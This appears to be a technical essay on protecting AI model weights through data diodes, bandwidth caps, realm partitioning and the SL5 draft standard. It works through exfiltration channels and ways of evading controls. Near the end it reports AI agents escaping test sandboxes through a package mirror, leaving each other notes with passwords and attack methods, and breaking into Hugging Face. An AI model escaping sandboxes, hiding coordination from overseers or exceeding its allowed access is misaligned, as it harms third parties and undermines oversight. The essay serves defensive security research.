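RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, published on August 4, 2026, proposes purpose-built facilities that would hold a trained model and run it for users. The design combines strict partitioning, data diodes and formally verified protocols between the partitions, which RAND calls realms. The software stays fixed, so the operators would have fewer reasons to bypass strict transfer rules than a company that changes its code every day.

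RAND's summary of the design does not give the number of realms, the direction of each diode or the route a question takes. It also gives no limit on the format, rate or volume of outgoing data. These choices determine how well such a site would protect its weights. A simple layout, which is not RAND's, can show what each choice has to achieve.

### What the site has to protect

The facilities aim for SL5. In 2024, RAND described the attacker at that level as roughly comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Such an attacker could bribe an employee or tamper with equipment before delivery, so the designer has to expect malware inside at least one realm.

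RAND's design is meant to protect the weights, the algorithms and the inference data, which includes users' questions and the model's answers. It also covers integrity, which RAND's 2024 study did not, because a secretly altered model could harm an intelligence agency as much as a stolen one.

When the formal rules protect both secrecy and integrity, questions and answers each need an exception, and the protocols between realms have to keep those exceptions narrow.

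The design covers trained models, so it does not protect the copy on the cluster where the developer trained the model. A thief would try that cluster first if it were easier to enter. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests keeping weights in a few places, such as the data center where the model was trained. Each would need equally strong protection.

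### One question through three realms

Suppose a site has an intake realm, an inference realm and a release realm. Only the inference realm holds weights.

1. A user on a government network sends a question, which crosses an inward-pointing diode to the intake realm.
2. The intake realm checks the question's length and characters and gives it a serial number. It sends both through a diode to the inference realm, and sends the serial number alone through a separate diode to the release realm.
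3. The inference realm runs the model on the question and produces an answer as a list of tokens.
4. The answer crosses an outward-pointing diode to the release realm. The inference realm has no other way to send data out.
5. The release realm checks that the serial number belongs to an unanswered question. It rejects any answer that is too long or contains a token outside the permitted list, and pads short answers to a standard length.
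6. At the next scheduled moment, the release realm sends the answer through another outward-pointing diode to the user's network.

The partitions limit what an attacker gains from one flaw. The intake realm is a likely target because its software reads text from strangers, but it holds no weights, and malware there cannot read anything from the inference realm. Malware in the release realm can read only answers. To steal the weights over the network, an attacker needs malware in the inference realm and has to send the weights through that realm's only outgoing diode.

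That diode would transmit a piece of the weights just as it transmits an answer, and with the inbound diodes it forms a two-way path, like the paired diodes around a guard. The serial numbers help by limiting the site to one answer per question. The rest of the protection has to come from limits on each answer and on the number of questions.

### How much could leave in the answers

If the site releases at most *K* answers a day, each *L* tokens long, from a vocabulary of *V* tokens, malware can send at most

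*B* = *K* × *L* × log₂ *V* bits a day.

The limit holds however the malware encodes the data, because each answer is one of only *V*<sup>*L*</sup> possibilities. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one token can carry about 16.6 bits, and a 500-token answer can carry about one kilobyte.

A site with 1,000 users who each ask 100 questions a day could leak at most 104 megabytes daily. At that rate, leaking a terabyte would take 26 years, and leaking the smallest copy that RAND advises planning for, a tenth of that size, would take two years and seven months. The limit RAND gave as an example in 2024, 1 percent of the weights a year, would allow the site only about 26,000 answers a day. These rules protect the weights mainly because the site has few users. A public service that released 100 million answers a day under the same rules could lose the whole terabyte in under ten days.

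Only gibberish answers could leak data this fast, and users would notice them. The site could also look for subtler changes by rerunning a sample of questions on a second machine in the inference realm. If malware altered 1 percent of 100,000 daily answers and the site rechecked 500 at random, the chance of missing every altered answer would be 0.99<sup>500</sup>, or 0.7 percent. If the malware altered only ten answers a day, the site would have a 78 percent chance of finding one within a month. By then the malware could have sent out at most about 300 kilobytes.

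Rechecking works only if the second machine is free of the same malware and would normally produce the same answer. Models often choose words partly at random, so both machines would have to use the same random numbers. Tiny differences in arithmetic between machines can still change a word, and malware can hide some data in any differences the checker tolerates.

Malware could also signal through the timing of answers or the way network software fills in packet headers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "Secure Gateway Device" that removes such channels. The device is meant for inspectors enforcing an international agreement on AI. Every cable between a data center and the outside has a tap that computes hashes, or short fingerprints, of the traffic. An inspector can later demand the original data behind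 a hash and have a separate facility check it.

For weights, this would mainly provide evidence after a theft, since nobody can recall a stolen copy. The gateway's handling of timing and headers would help prevent a theft. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus a comparatively small amount for parts. Their device is a separate proposal from RAND's data center.

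### What a proof about a link can establish

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a design meets a written specification in every situation the specification covers, whereas a test covers only the cases someone tried. RAND calls its approach "concept-to-circuit" and reserves formal methods for the components that need high assurance, which it wants to keep minimal and purpose-built. A short program or simple circuit between realms can realistically be proven correct, but the drivers and serving software that run a large model are far bigger and would be much harder to verify.

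For example, a rule might allow at most *K* answers to leave each day. The release circuit keeps a count *c* that starts at zero. It releases an answer only if *c* is below *K*, then adds one to *c*. If *c* was at most *K* before a step, it is still at most *K* afterwards, so the count can never exceed the limit, whatever the inference realm sends.

The proof depends on assumptions that an attacker may try to break:

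- Nobody can reset the count early. If a power cut sets it back to zero, someone who can switch the power off and on gets a new allowance each time.
- The clock that starts a new day cannot run fast.
- The manufactured circuit matches the design that the engineers verified.
- No other cable leaves the inference realm.

The first two belong in the specification, where engineers can deal with them by storing the count permanently and protecting the clock. The last two are facts about a particular building, so people have to check them by inspecting the equipment and tracing the cables.

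A stronger goal would be noninterference, the property that evaluators used for Australia's Interactive Link. Here it would mean that nothing in the inference realm could affect what users see. No useful AI system can satisfy it, because its answers depend on its weights. A proof can at most show that the inference realm affects the outside only through the permitted tokens and that their number stays within the limit, but not that those tokens are an honest answer.

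Srinivasan and Vasu (2026), in *Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing*, avoid this exception by moving the model to the user. Their proposed terminal runs the model locally and receives data over a one-way broadcast or a diode, with no return path to any outside network. The user reads the answer at the terminal, so the answer never has to cross a boundary. They argue formally that this reduces the threats to the terminal, under an adversary model they define.

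The terminal is better suited to a user who wants to keep questions private than to a developer who wants to keep weights secret, because every terminal must contain a copy of the model, and a thief could carry one away. A central site sends answers outside, but only one building needs guards.

### Loading, repairs and monitoring

A site that receives one new model a year does not need a permanent high-capacity link to import it. Staff could bring the weights in on an encrypted drive that never leaves the site again. They could then compare the model's fingerprint with one that the developer sent by another route. This check would reveal any change made in transit, but not a backdoor inserted during training.

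Keeping the software fixed avoids the daily patches that cause trouble at other isolated sites. But it also gives attackers more time, because a flaw found in the second month is still there in the tenth. An attacker who has the same serving software elsewhere can study it without touching the site.

Replacing the system periodically would reduce this risk. Engineers could prepare and test a complete new system on separate machines, then switch over and wipe the old one. That would remove known flaws and probably most malware. The site would need spare machines during the change, and the new software would need as much checking as the original.

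Monitoring is harder to arrange than it looks, because a feed of logs can also carry stolen data. The nuclear plant in the earlier example sent out 200 kilobytes of sensor readings per second. A feed of that size from the inference realm could leak 17 gigabytes a day, or a terabyte in 58 days. That is about 170 times as much as the answers could leak, so limiting the answers would make little difference.

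The site could keep detailed logs inside for staff to read there. A panel of 100 on/off indicators, updated once a minute, could show outside staff whether the machines were running and could leak at most 18 kilobytes a day. Outside staff could not diagnose a fault from the indicators, so someone with access to the building would have to be on call.

### What users give up

RAND acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for general use. It recommends the facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot deployments.

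Limited connectivity would rule out much of what people now expect from an AI agent. A model that searches the web or operates a company's software sends out a message at each step, and malware could control the contents of those messages. The site would have to block them or count them against the outbound limit. A diode could bring in reference material without adding to the outbound data, so an emergency service's model could consult weather forecasts and maps stored inside the site, although it could not order an ambulance.

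With fixed software, the site's models would also become outdated. If an agency installed a model in January, a much better one might be on the open market by summer, and staff would be tempted to use it for work that should stay inside the site. The military's experience with flash drives suggests that a ban alone would not remove the temptation.

Restricted access makes ordinary repairs slow. If a site had 1,000 AI chips and 5 percent failed each year, technicians would have to go in about once a week. Installing spares in advance would reduce the visits, and the site could leave failed chips in place until the next full replacement, but it would be paying for spares that sit unused for months.

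An intelligence agency can accept these drawbacks more easily than a company with millions of customers can. The agency already vets its users, many of whom work in guarded buildings without internet access. They also ask far fewer questions than the public would, which keeps the amount of data leaving the data center small.

### How confidential computing differs

Most commercial work on protecting weights in use relies on confidential computing, in which a processor keeps data encrypted except inside an isolated area that the machine's owner cannot read. Cohere's *Security Model* explains that without confidential computing, the company that supplies the servers can read anything in their memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a single method, which they call confidential inference, for keeping both users' data and the model secret.

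*A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a newer example, OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest standard. The developer gives the customer encrypted weights. Before the customer's server can decrypt them, its processor sends a signed report of its identity and the software it is running, a step called attestation. A key broker checks the report against the developer's conditions and releases the key only if the report meets them.

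Confidential computing limits where weights can be read, and a diode limits which way data can travel. If an attacker exploits a flaw in approved software after it has received the key, attestation will not undo the release, and the software may be able to send the weights out over its normal connection. A diode and an output limit would still restrict that attacker. They would not stop an administrator with physical access from reading the server's memory, but confidential computing makes that much harder.

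The guarantee depends on the chip keeping its signing key secret. As Help Net Security points out, a signature looks just as valid when an attacker has extracted the key from the hardware, and researchers have documented physical attacks on such chips. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda published in July 2026, says these protections were not built for sustained attacks by highly capable adversaries. It calls for a secure weight module, a tamper-resistant device that would store the weights and do all the computing on them, with a minimal outside interface. The module is similar to RAND's idea, but at the scale of a device instead of a building, and it is still a proposal.

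Confidential computing's advantage is that companies can buy it now and lose little speed. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports up to 98 percent of normal performance on the company's own benchmarks, with protection across as many as eight connected chips. An SL5 site could use both methods. Anthropic describes confidential inference as "one component" of its effort to secure its models. Guards at a closed site would also make physical attacks on the chips harder.

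### Can it be built today?

RAND says secure inference data centers "can be implemented today using proven technologies". The same summary recommends that interested organizations begin detailed design and prototyping, so the claim is about the available parts, not a finished design.

Many of the parts already exist. Companies sell diodes that have passed the strictest public evaluations, and governments operate guarded buildings and isolated classified clouds. The links between realms would probably need the most new work. Engineers would have to write specifications for AI traffic, prove that the circuits meet them, and show that the finished site matches the proofs. Joining proven parts can also create a route that no single part had, such as one through a shared management console.

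RAND's 2024 study was much less optimistic about reaching SL5, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites it for the view that security against the most capable states could take many years. The two positions conflict less if the new claim applies only to a small site that runs a finished model for approved users, because securing a whole company, with its researchers, training runs and public service, is a larger task.

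Three weeks after the data center report, RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) set out 262 controls against criminal groups and insiders, designed for organizations to introduce within six to 12 months. SL5 is two levels higher and needs a special building, so a complete SL5 site would very likely take longer. If work on a new guard for the US government's approved list began in August 2026, development and laboratory testing at the usual pace would finish between early 2029 and spring 2032. A US agency could save time by adapting an approved product.

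There seems to be no public example of a working site and no published critique of the design, which RAND released only two months ago. A cheap prototype could settle some of the uncertainty. A few servers running an openly available model would be enough to test whether the links between realms enforce their limits, and a hired team could try to get the weights out without putting a valuable model at risk.

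## The SL5 draft standard: a weight enclave with a physically capped exit

A company that has to let answers out of a protected network can make the exit too slow for stealing the weights to be practical. The SL5 draft standard takes this approach. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group that includes engineers from AI companies and government security specialists, posted version 0.1, dated March 2026, on the public paper archive arXiv in May. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and new chips, because the task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

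Thiergart and colleagues had in mind a company whose models are close to doing AI research by themselves. They expect such a company to gain more from using its models for internal research than from selling access to them. The draft therefore covers development, training and internal use, and prohibits any external network connection, so a company could not use the same network to sell model outputs over the internet.

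### Inside the weight enclave

An air gap surrounds the whole SL5 Network, which may span several sites. Inside the network, weight enclaves hold the weights and every system that needs direct access to them, including those for training, running and studying the models. Researchers, less capable models and experiments designed by the AI are outside the enclaves but behind the air gap. A thief who got weights out of an enclave would therefore have to collect them on the wider network and then get them across the air gap, for example on a smuggled drive.

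The AI chips in an enclave themselves verify that the company has signed the code they run, and nobody may write code there interactively. An attacker could still use what the draft calls composition attacks, which combine individually harmless operations. For example, one approved operation might copy part of the memory into a buffer, and another might send that buffer out as an answer. Thiergart and colleagues suggest having firmware enforce an approved sequence of operations, or merging operations into larger programs that engineers can verify as a whole. They say current chips lack mechanisms to prevent these attacks, so a designer should assume that malware may control what an enclave sends.

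Control SC-7(21) isolates the enclaves. Each must be in a single facility, and a company with several enclaves may not connect them directly by network. The broader SL5 Network may have links between sites if two encryptors in series, from different suppliers, protect each link, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. The task force lists as an open question whether this would withstand an attack by a state.

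The rule that large transfers must travel on encrypted media seriously constrains training one model at several sites. The sites have to exchange gradients, the adjustments computed during training, which can take up as much space as the model. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that some kinds of training could work with one exchange a day by courier, but concede that distributed training may be infeasible.

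The exit is covered by SC-7(10), a NIST control that requires organizations to prevent the removal of protected data and to test whether they can. NIST's suggested techniques mostly involve recognizing or blocking suspicious traffic. The draft adds "physical bandwidth limitation on outbound flows", which would limit a leak even if nobody recognized it. The draft's content filters look for incoming attacks. For example, AC-4(15) lets organizations define the "unsanctioned information" to filter for, and the draft lists poisoned data and other attacks on models, but not stolen weights.

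SC-7(10) assumes that the weights are "substantially larger than required outputs crossing the boundary". If they are not, the company needs other controls. The draft does not set the size of the cap, which is to be worked out from the size of the model and the expected attacker.

### Greenblatt's size argument

Ryan Greenblatt argued for such limits in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), though he did not claim to have invented the idea. He compared a model's size with the total amount of text it would write while in service.

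Greenblatt's estimate starts from Chinchilla scaling, a rule of thumb that efficient training uses about 20 tokens for each parameter (one of the numbers that make up the weights). If a company expected to run its best model on vastly more tokens than it used in training, it would probably do better to spend more on training. He therefore expected the model to process at most 10 or 100 times as many tokens in use as in training, and possibly fewer than in training. Many of the tokens processed in use are also prompts, which go into the model and do not need to be sent out.

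Suppose a model has a trillion parameters of one byte each, so its weights take up a terabyte. In service, it processes 20 trillion tokens, of which it generates 2 trillion. At two bytes per token, that output comes to 4 terabytes. An exit with enough capacity for all of it could instead carry four copies of the weights.

Greenblatt proposed to shrink the text with the help of a weaker model that the company could afford to lose.

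1. An outer data center receives a question, gives it an identifier and sends both to an inner data center, the only one that holds the valuable weights.
2. The inner data center generates an answer and compresses it using the weaker model's predictions.
3. The compressed answer and the identifier return to the outer data center.
4. The outer data center restores the full text with its own copy of the weaker model and sends it to the user.

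The compression method, arithmetic coding, uses about log₂(1/*p*) bits for a token to which the weaker model gave probability *p*. A token given a 50 percent probability takes one bit, and one given 93 percent takes a tenth of a bit. Greenblatt thought an average of 0.1 bits per token was plausible but called himself "radically uncertain". At that rate, the two trillion tokens would shrink from 4 terabytes to 25 gigabytes, which is 2.5 percent of the size of the weights.

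This compression could make theft harder to notice. If malware sent stolen data in place of a compressed answer, the outer data center would decode it into plausible text in the weaker model's style, so users would see irrelevant or mediocre answers instead of gibberish.

Greenblatt, who said he was not a security expert, estimated a 25 percent or so chance that his proposal could cheaply force attackers to break into the building. He gave about 60 percent to the weaker claim that compressing outputs and restricting uploads would be a useful line of defense.

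*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) says that Anthropic has since included limits on outgoing bandwidth in its ASL-3 protections, its security measures for more capable models. The paper does not say how high the limits are or what enforces them. The SL5 draft is closer to Greenblatt's layout. Its enclave corresponds to his inner data center, and the air-gapped network around the enclave corresponds to an intermediate zone he proposed for approved researchers. The draft also repeats his suggestion to keep the model's reasoning inside the enclave, but its examples of saving bandwidth do not include compression against a weaker model.

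### A terabyte through a narrow exit

The time needed to steal a file is its size divided by the data rate of the exit. RAND advises planning for a stolen copy one-tenth the size of the weights, and the last column uses that size.

| Outbound cap | 1 terabyte | 100 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 kbit/s, about 1 percent of a terabyte a year | 100 years | 10 years |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 9 days |
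| 11.5 Mbit/s | 8 days | 19 hours |
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |

Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a node of 72 GPUs serving text needs to send about 1.4 megabytes a second, or roughly 11.5 Mbit/s. A cap that lets the node run at full speed would therefore also let a terabyte out in about eight days. A cap of 1 Mbit/s would extend that to three months, but the node could then send less than a tenth of the text it would send at full speed.

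Where the cap is applied matters as much as its rate. If an enclave had 100 such nodes, each with its own 11.5 Mbit/s cap and its own copy of the weights, malware could send a different hundredth of the file from each node and finish in under two hours. The company therefore has to cap the combined rate of all traffic leaving the enclave, including logs.

If the 100 nodes shared one 1 Mbit/s cap, they could send about 62,500 tokens a second at two bytes each. A thousand researchers reading ten tokens a second each would need only 160 kbit/s, and at that cap a terabyte would take 19 months to send. AI systems that write code and run experiments all day need much more bandwidth, so the company has to decide how much of their work stays inside the enclave.

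Keeping the reasoning in the enclave helps most when the model writes far more reasoning than answer. If nine-tenths of a node's tokens are reasoning, removing them cuts the flow from 11.5 to 1.15 Mbit/s, and with a cap at that rate, a terabyte would take 80 days to leave. Compressing the remaining text to 0.1 bits per token, as Greenblatt hopes is possible, would cut the flow to 7.2 kbit/s and extend the time to 35 years. Even then, the flow from one node would be nearly three times the 1 percent a year allowed in RAND's example.

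Experiments could also use less of the exit's bandwidth. Under the draft, research code that the models write runs outside the enclave, so it has to pass through the exit. If the models sent out 10,000 experiments a day with 50 kilobytes of code each, they would need 500 megabytes a day, enough to leak a terabyte in five and a half years. Thiergart and colleagues suggest sending out only high-level plans, which less capable models on the wider network would turn into code. At two kilobytes per plan, leaking a terabyte would take 137 years, but the less capable models would probably make more mistakes in the code.

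The size argument would be much weaker for a large public service. At the speed assumed in the 1.4-megabyte estimate, one node generates 720,000 tokens a second, or two trillion in about a month. A few hundred nodes would generate that many in hours. Greenblatt warned that his estimate fits a company's best model better than cheaper models built for heavy use. The draft avoids the most difficult case by focusing on internal research.

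### Three ways to enforce a cap

The simplest cap is a connection that cannot run faster than the limit. A serial port, the slow connector once common on PCs, sends about 11.5 kilobytes a second at its traditional top setting of 115,200 bits per second. At that rate, a terabyte would take two years and nine months. But software can set some serial chips to run much faster, and can switch many Ethernet ports between 10 Mbit/s and 1 Gbit/s. The limit is physical only if a component, such as a light sensor, cannot respond to a faster signal.

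To raise such a limit, someone must reach the equipment and replace the part. An inspector can compare the installed part with a photograph or a sealed spare, or send data at full speed from inside and measure what arrives. The exfiltration tests that SC-7(10) requires could include this measurement. Greenblatt recommended upload cables with a low physical limit and optical splitters that feed several independent monitors. If one monitor had a backdoor, another could still show the excess traffic.

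*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes equipment with a physical switch between two speeds, about 1 Mbit/s and 400 Gbit/s. The aim is to prevent groups of chips from training a large model together, not to prevent theft. Operators could use the fast setting every 48 hours or so to load a model. Random inspections, cameras and supply-chain monitoring would reveal changes to the cables and equipment. A switch that opened both directions would be unsafe for an enclave, because a terabyte could leave in 20 seconds at 400 Gbit/s.

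An enclave can avoid this by loading data through a fast import diode and leaving the slow exit unchanged. The diode also saves outbound bandwidth because the receiver sends no acknowledgments back through it. On an ordinary connection, the receiver might send a 64-byte acknowledgment for every two 1,460-byte pieces of data. Importing at 10 Gbit/s would then require about 200 Mbit/s of acknowledgments, far more than a 1 Mbit/s exit could carry.

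Another way to cap the exit's rate is to tie it to a clock. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) describes a limiter for traffic inside a GPU that passes at most one response every *C* clock cycles. It needs only a counter, a comparator and a little storage. A similar circuit at the exit of an enclave could release one 64-bit block every 6,400 cycles of a 100-megahertz clock, or 1 Mbit/s. If it sent a block every interval, using padding when there was no data, the timing would carry no information, whereas the NRL Pump's random delays could only reduce leaks through timing.

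The GPU design allows *C* to change while the chip is running, and the new limit takes effect within one cycle, so anyone who controls that setting can raise the cap. An enclave's designers would do better to wire *C* into the circuit, so that changing it would require replacing the chip. An intruder in the building could still fit a faster clock and double the rate without touching the counter. A second counter outside the enclave, with its own clock, would reveal the change.

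The easiest option to buy is a separate device that counts traffic and delays any over the cap. One candidate is a data processing unit (DPU), a network device with its own processors. NVIDIA's *Networking Solutions* describes the BlueField-3 DPU, which handles 400 Gbit/s and runs network services on its Arm cores. AMD describes placing its DPU in the network path, where it takes only power from the server and administrators manage it over the network.

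A DPU in AMD's arrangement would keep enforcing its limit even if malware took over the server. But administrators could raise the limit remotely, and so could an intruder who obtained their access or exploited a flaw in the device's software. The company could require two people to approve a change, as the draft does for critical operations involving the protected models. It could also check the device's software against an approved fingerprint, although a thorough intruder might falsify the result.

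An independent measurement is harder to falsify. *Network Traffic Hashing*, by the engineering firm Amodo, describes tapping a link and fingerprinting its traffic, as Cankaya and colleagues' gateway would. A simple byte counter at the same point could show that the limiter had let too much through. It would not stop the data, so someone would have to be ready to disconnect the link.

### What people have built

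Amodo has also built a limiter for individual trays, the removable units that hold servers in a rack. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that this 2026 prototype uses DPUs and call it a success, but they do not give the DPU model or the rate. Since DPUs are programmable, the limit probably depends on software. The limit would still be much harder for a compromised server to change than a setting on the server itself.

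Sarbakysh and Moskvin built their own prototype entirely in software on two rented machines with two GPUs each. A program on each machine reported its network traffic, and a central server raised an alarm when the traffic passed a threshold. They proposed a limit of 1 megabyte per second for their setup. The prototype was designed to show an outside inspector that a company was not training a large model. The inspector would have to trust a program running on the company's machines, which they call "trivially spoofable".

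The monitor also took a reading only every 15 seconds, so someone could send a burst between readings. A separate alarm went off when the total passed 2 gigabytes in an hour, but a thief who stayed just below that limit could still take a terabyte in three weeks.

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes a cap of 1 Gbit/s in each direction for every group of 72 GPUs, averaged over a minute. The company had not yet built it. The cap is meant to make it uneconomic to train models much larger than today's. An appendix generated with an AI research tool estimates that text output needs only 1 to 2 megabytes a second, but Lucid Computing chose a looser limit to allow for images and other heavy uses. The cap would be useless against theft, because a terabyte could leave in 2.2 hours.

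Two of Lucid Computing's ideas would still help an enclave. The company suggests placing limiters from different manufacturers in series, so that each party can trust its own. The lower limit applies, and an attacker would have to change both to raise it. Its design also moves web searches and other tools outside the group of GPUs. The model sends out a short, structured request, and a separate system carries it out and returns the result as a new question. As with ship reports, a fixed format would leave malware less room to hide data.

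No one appears to have published a prototype of an exit for protecting weights in which a physical component sets the data rate. The SL5 draft calls for "physical bandwidth limitation" but also describes it as "hardware-enforced rate limiting". A DPU might satisfy the second phrase, even though a software change could raise its limit. The next version should specify whether a limit that software can change is acceptable against attackers as capable as those SL5 assumes.

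### How a cap differs from a diode

An import diode guarantees that nothing leaves over the link, no matter how long an attacker waits or how small the secret is. With a rate cap, the total that leaves can be as large as the rate multiplied by the time, so an attacker could still take the weights a piece at a time while the cap works as designed.

Thiergart and colleagues say the cap would prevent theft of the weights "even if attempts go undetected". That is true only if the theft would take longer than the weights stay valuable. A company with a 1 Mbit/s cap and a one-terabyte model would need to discover the leak within three months, or within nine days if the thief wanted only the smaller copy. At 2.5 kbit/s, it could miss the leak for years and probably still be safe.

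A company can make a slow theft harder without lowering the cap. Many models work the same after someone reorders their neurons, the units that make up each layer. Greenblatt suggested reordering them regularly so that pieces stolen on different days would not fit together. The thief would then have to work out each new order or send more data. If the malware could see every reordering, it might restore the original order before sending anything.

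Both devices fail if there is another route out, but a cap can also weaken while the equipment stays the same. A developer might find a way to pack the same abilities into a much smaller model, and at 1 Mbit/s a 50-gigabyte model would take less than five days to copy out. Managers may also raise the limit before a deadline and forget to lower it, or approve a second exit that doubles the total. The developer therefore has to recalculate the cap for every new model and connection, which a diode does not require.

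Combining a capped exit with an inbound link also restores two-way communication between an attacker and any malware inside the enclave. A remote command session needs only a few kilobytes a second, so a 1 Mbit/s cap would not prevent one.

### Secrets that fit through any cap

Any exit cap high enough to let useful answers out is too high to protect small files. A 256-bit encryption key would pass through a 1 Mbit/s exit in about a quarter of a millisecond and a 2.5 kbit/s exit in a tenth of a second. A 30-kilobyte description of a new training method would take a quarter of a second at the higher rate and a minute and a half at the lower one. A 100-megabyte collection of source code would take 13 minutes at the higher rate and less than four days at the lower one.

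The assets SL5 has to protect, according to Thiergart and colleagues, include research and software that could help an adversary build comparable models. Much of this is on the wider network because researchers use it there. Its protection depends on the air gap, staff vetting and controls on what people carry out of the building, but no hardware can stop an employee from leaving with a training method they remember.

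Keys are more dangerous to lose because even a small leak of them can lead to the theft of the weights. A thief who has the key to a courier's drive needs only to steal or copy the drive, which bypasses the cap on the network. The draft requires AI chips in the enclave to keep their keys in a dedicated secure element that the host computer cannot read. The drive keys need the same protection, in a device that can decrypt the data but has no command for exporting the key.

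## Which data flows of an AI cluster could run one way

An AI cluster has many connections to the outside, and a company has to decide separately how to protect each one. It can use a diode, a guard, a bandwidth cap or physical media, or keep the flow inside the protected network. The choice depends on which way the data travels, how much there is, and whether the sender needs a reply.

### Where to draw the boundary

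*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft numbered SP 800-239, divides an AI data center's computing systems into four zones. The draft was open for public comment until September 25.

- The computing zone contains the AI chips that train and run models.
- The data storage zone holds training data and saved copies of models.
- The access zone connects the data center to users and outside networks.
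- The management zone schedules jobs, configures machines and monitors security.

The computing and storage zones hold weights, so both belong inside the protected network. The management zone belongs there too, because anyone who controls it can change the software on the machines that hold the weights. The access zone is where data crosses the boundary.

Two systems in the access zone handle most of the data that crosses the cluster's boundary. An AI gateway receives requests from customers' applications and passes them to the right servers. A data transfer node moves large files in both directions between outside and inside storage. Guo and Tomlinson say that some high-security data centers could limit the rate of traffic through incoming and outgoing gateways. A company protecting weights could go further and replace the transfer node with two machines, a fast one that only imports data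 and a slow one that only exports it.

Devices at a cluster's boundary handle only a small part of its traffic. During training, most data moves between chips inside the cluster, at volumes that make inspection much less useful, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026). A diode or guard at the boundary therefore won't detect an intruder who moves from one machine to another inside the cluster.

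### Training data

Training data is the easiest flow to run one way, because it only has to come in. Suppose a company wants to import 15 trillion tokens, stored at 4 bytes each:

15 trillion × 4 bytes = 60 terabytes = 480 trillion bits.

A 10 Gbit/s diode would carry this in about 13 hours. Training runs last weeks or months, so the delay hardly matters.

The actual transfer would take longer. CybersecTools' *Sphyrna NGXS AGW-200* lists a maximum throughput of 20 Gbit/s for a gateway with 25 Gbit/s connections. If a 10 Gbit/s diode also reached only 80 percent of its nominal speed, the import would take almost 17 hours. Adding 12.5 percent repair data, as in one UDPcast setting that Story and den Besten tested, would increase that to nearly 19 hours.

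Some pieces may still go missing. Even a perfect score in those tests could not rule out a failure rate of 3 in every 10,000 gigabits sent. At that rate, 144 of the dataset's 480,000 gigabits would fail. Software inside could list the missing pieces, and someone could read the 144 numbers to the sending side over the telephone. The company could also send everything twice. If failures were independent, the chance that at least one piece failed both times would be about 4 percent.

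Video takes much longer to transfer. A petabyte would need a little over nine days at 10 Gbit/s. Faster diodes, or several in parallel, would shorten this without creating a path for the weights to leave.

The diode does not check the data, so an attacker could plant text on a public website that teaches the model to misbehave, and the diode would deliver it. Screening may not catch this text. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available defenses are insufficient against sophisticated attackers. The company should screen the data before import, but also record where each file came from so that it can find and remove a bad source later.

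Some AI systems also look up documents while answering a question. If the documents are stored outside the cluster, the system has to send out a query for each lookup. The company can avoid this by importing the whole collection through the diode and searching it inside, although the copy will be slightly out of date.

### Code, packages and firmware

Code also travels inward, but programmers' tools usually rely on two-way communication. An import diode blocks the request that an installer sends to an online registry, which would otherwise return a software package and a list of the other packages it depends on.

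The company can instead copy an approved part of the registry into the protected network and update it on a schedule. At 10 Gbit/s, a 2-terabyte copy would take 27 minutes to transfer. Programs inside would install packages from the copy. If a package was missing, someone would have to request it by another route and wait for the next update.

Code needs stricter checks than training data because it can do damage as soon as it runs. The company can test and sign each package outside the cluster, and a machine inside can reject anything without a valid signature.

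Firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls hardware, needs the most care. Guo and Tomlinson warn that malicious firmware can survive an operating system reinstall or a disk replacement. It can also evade security software that runs on the operating system. Firmware updates are small and infrequent, so staff could test each one on a spare server before installing it on thousands. They could send updates through the diode or carry them in on media that the servers cannot write to.

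Administrators often install firmware through a baseboard management controller, a small processor on each server that works even when the main computer is off. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that an attacker who takes over the management systems could spread through the whole cluster. Hardware makers therefore should not get a remote connection to these controllers, and staff can install the updates from inside instead.

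### The package mirror in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped onto the internet through a service meant to let them install packages safely. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI described the incident in a technical report in August.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The models ran as agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers without direct internet access. Some tasks required extra software, so OpenAI let the agents use an internal mirror of public package registries. The mirror was supposed to be safer than letting each sandbox contact the registries directly.

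The mirror, however, had its own internet connection for downloading packages, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents could send requests to the mirror, and they exploited flaws in its software to make it forward those requests to other sites.

The mirror also let agents communicate, although they were supposed to work separately. From May, some left notes there for others to read. They later used these notes to share passwords and attack methods.

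OpenAI took the mirror offline on July 5 after discovering that someone had gained administrator access to it. The company blocked the vulnerable routes it had found and resumed the tests on July 7. The next day, agents reached the internet through a different flaw. Between July 11 and 13, they compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems while looking for solutions to their test tasks. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19 and connected it to the attack the following day.

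Malware in a network that holds model weights could use a similar mirror to send the weights out, although the agents were not trying to steal any. OpenAI had removed the sandboxes' direct internet access but left an indirect route through a shared service. To find such routes, a company has to trace every service the protected machines can reach and every network those services can reach.

OpenAI has since restricted outbound connections across its research clusters. It no longer allows high-risk workloads any direct or indirect internet access, except through a service that supplies cached web content for specific tasks. The new design uses separate controls around each sandbox and around the cluster, so one flaw should not be enough to allow an escape. OpenAI describes firewalls and network gateways but does not mention a diode.

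### Would a diode have stopped the agents?

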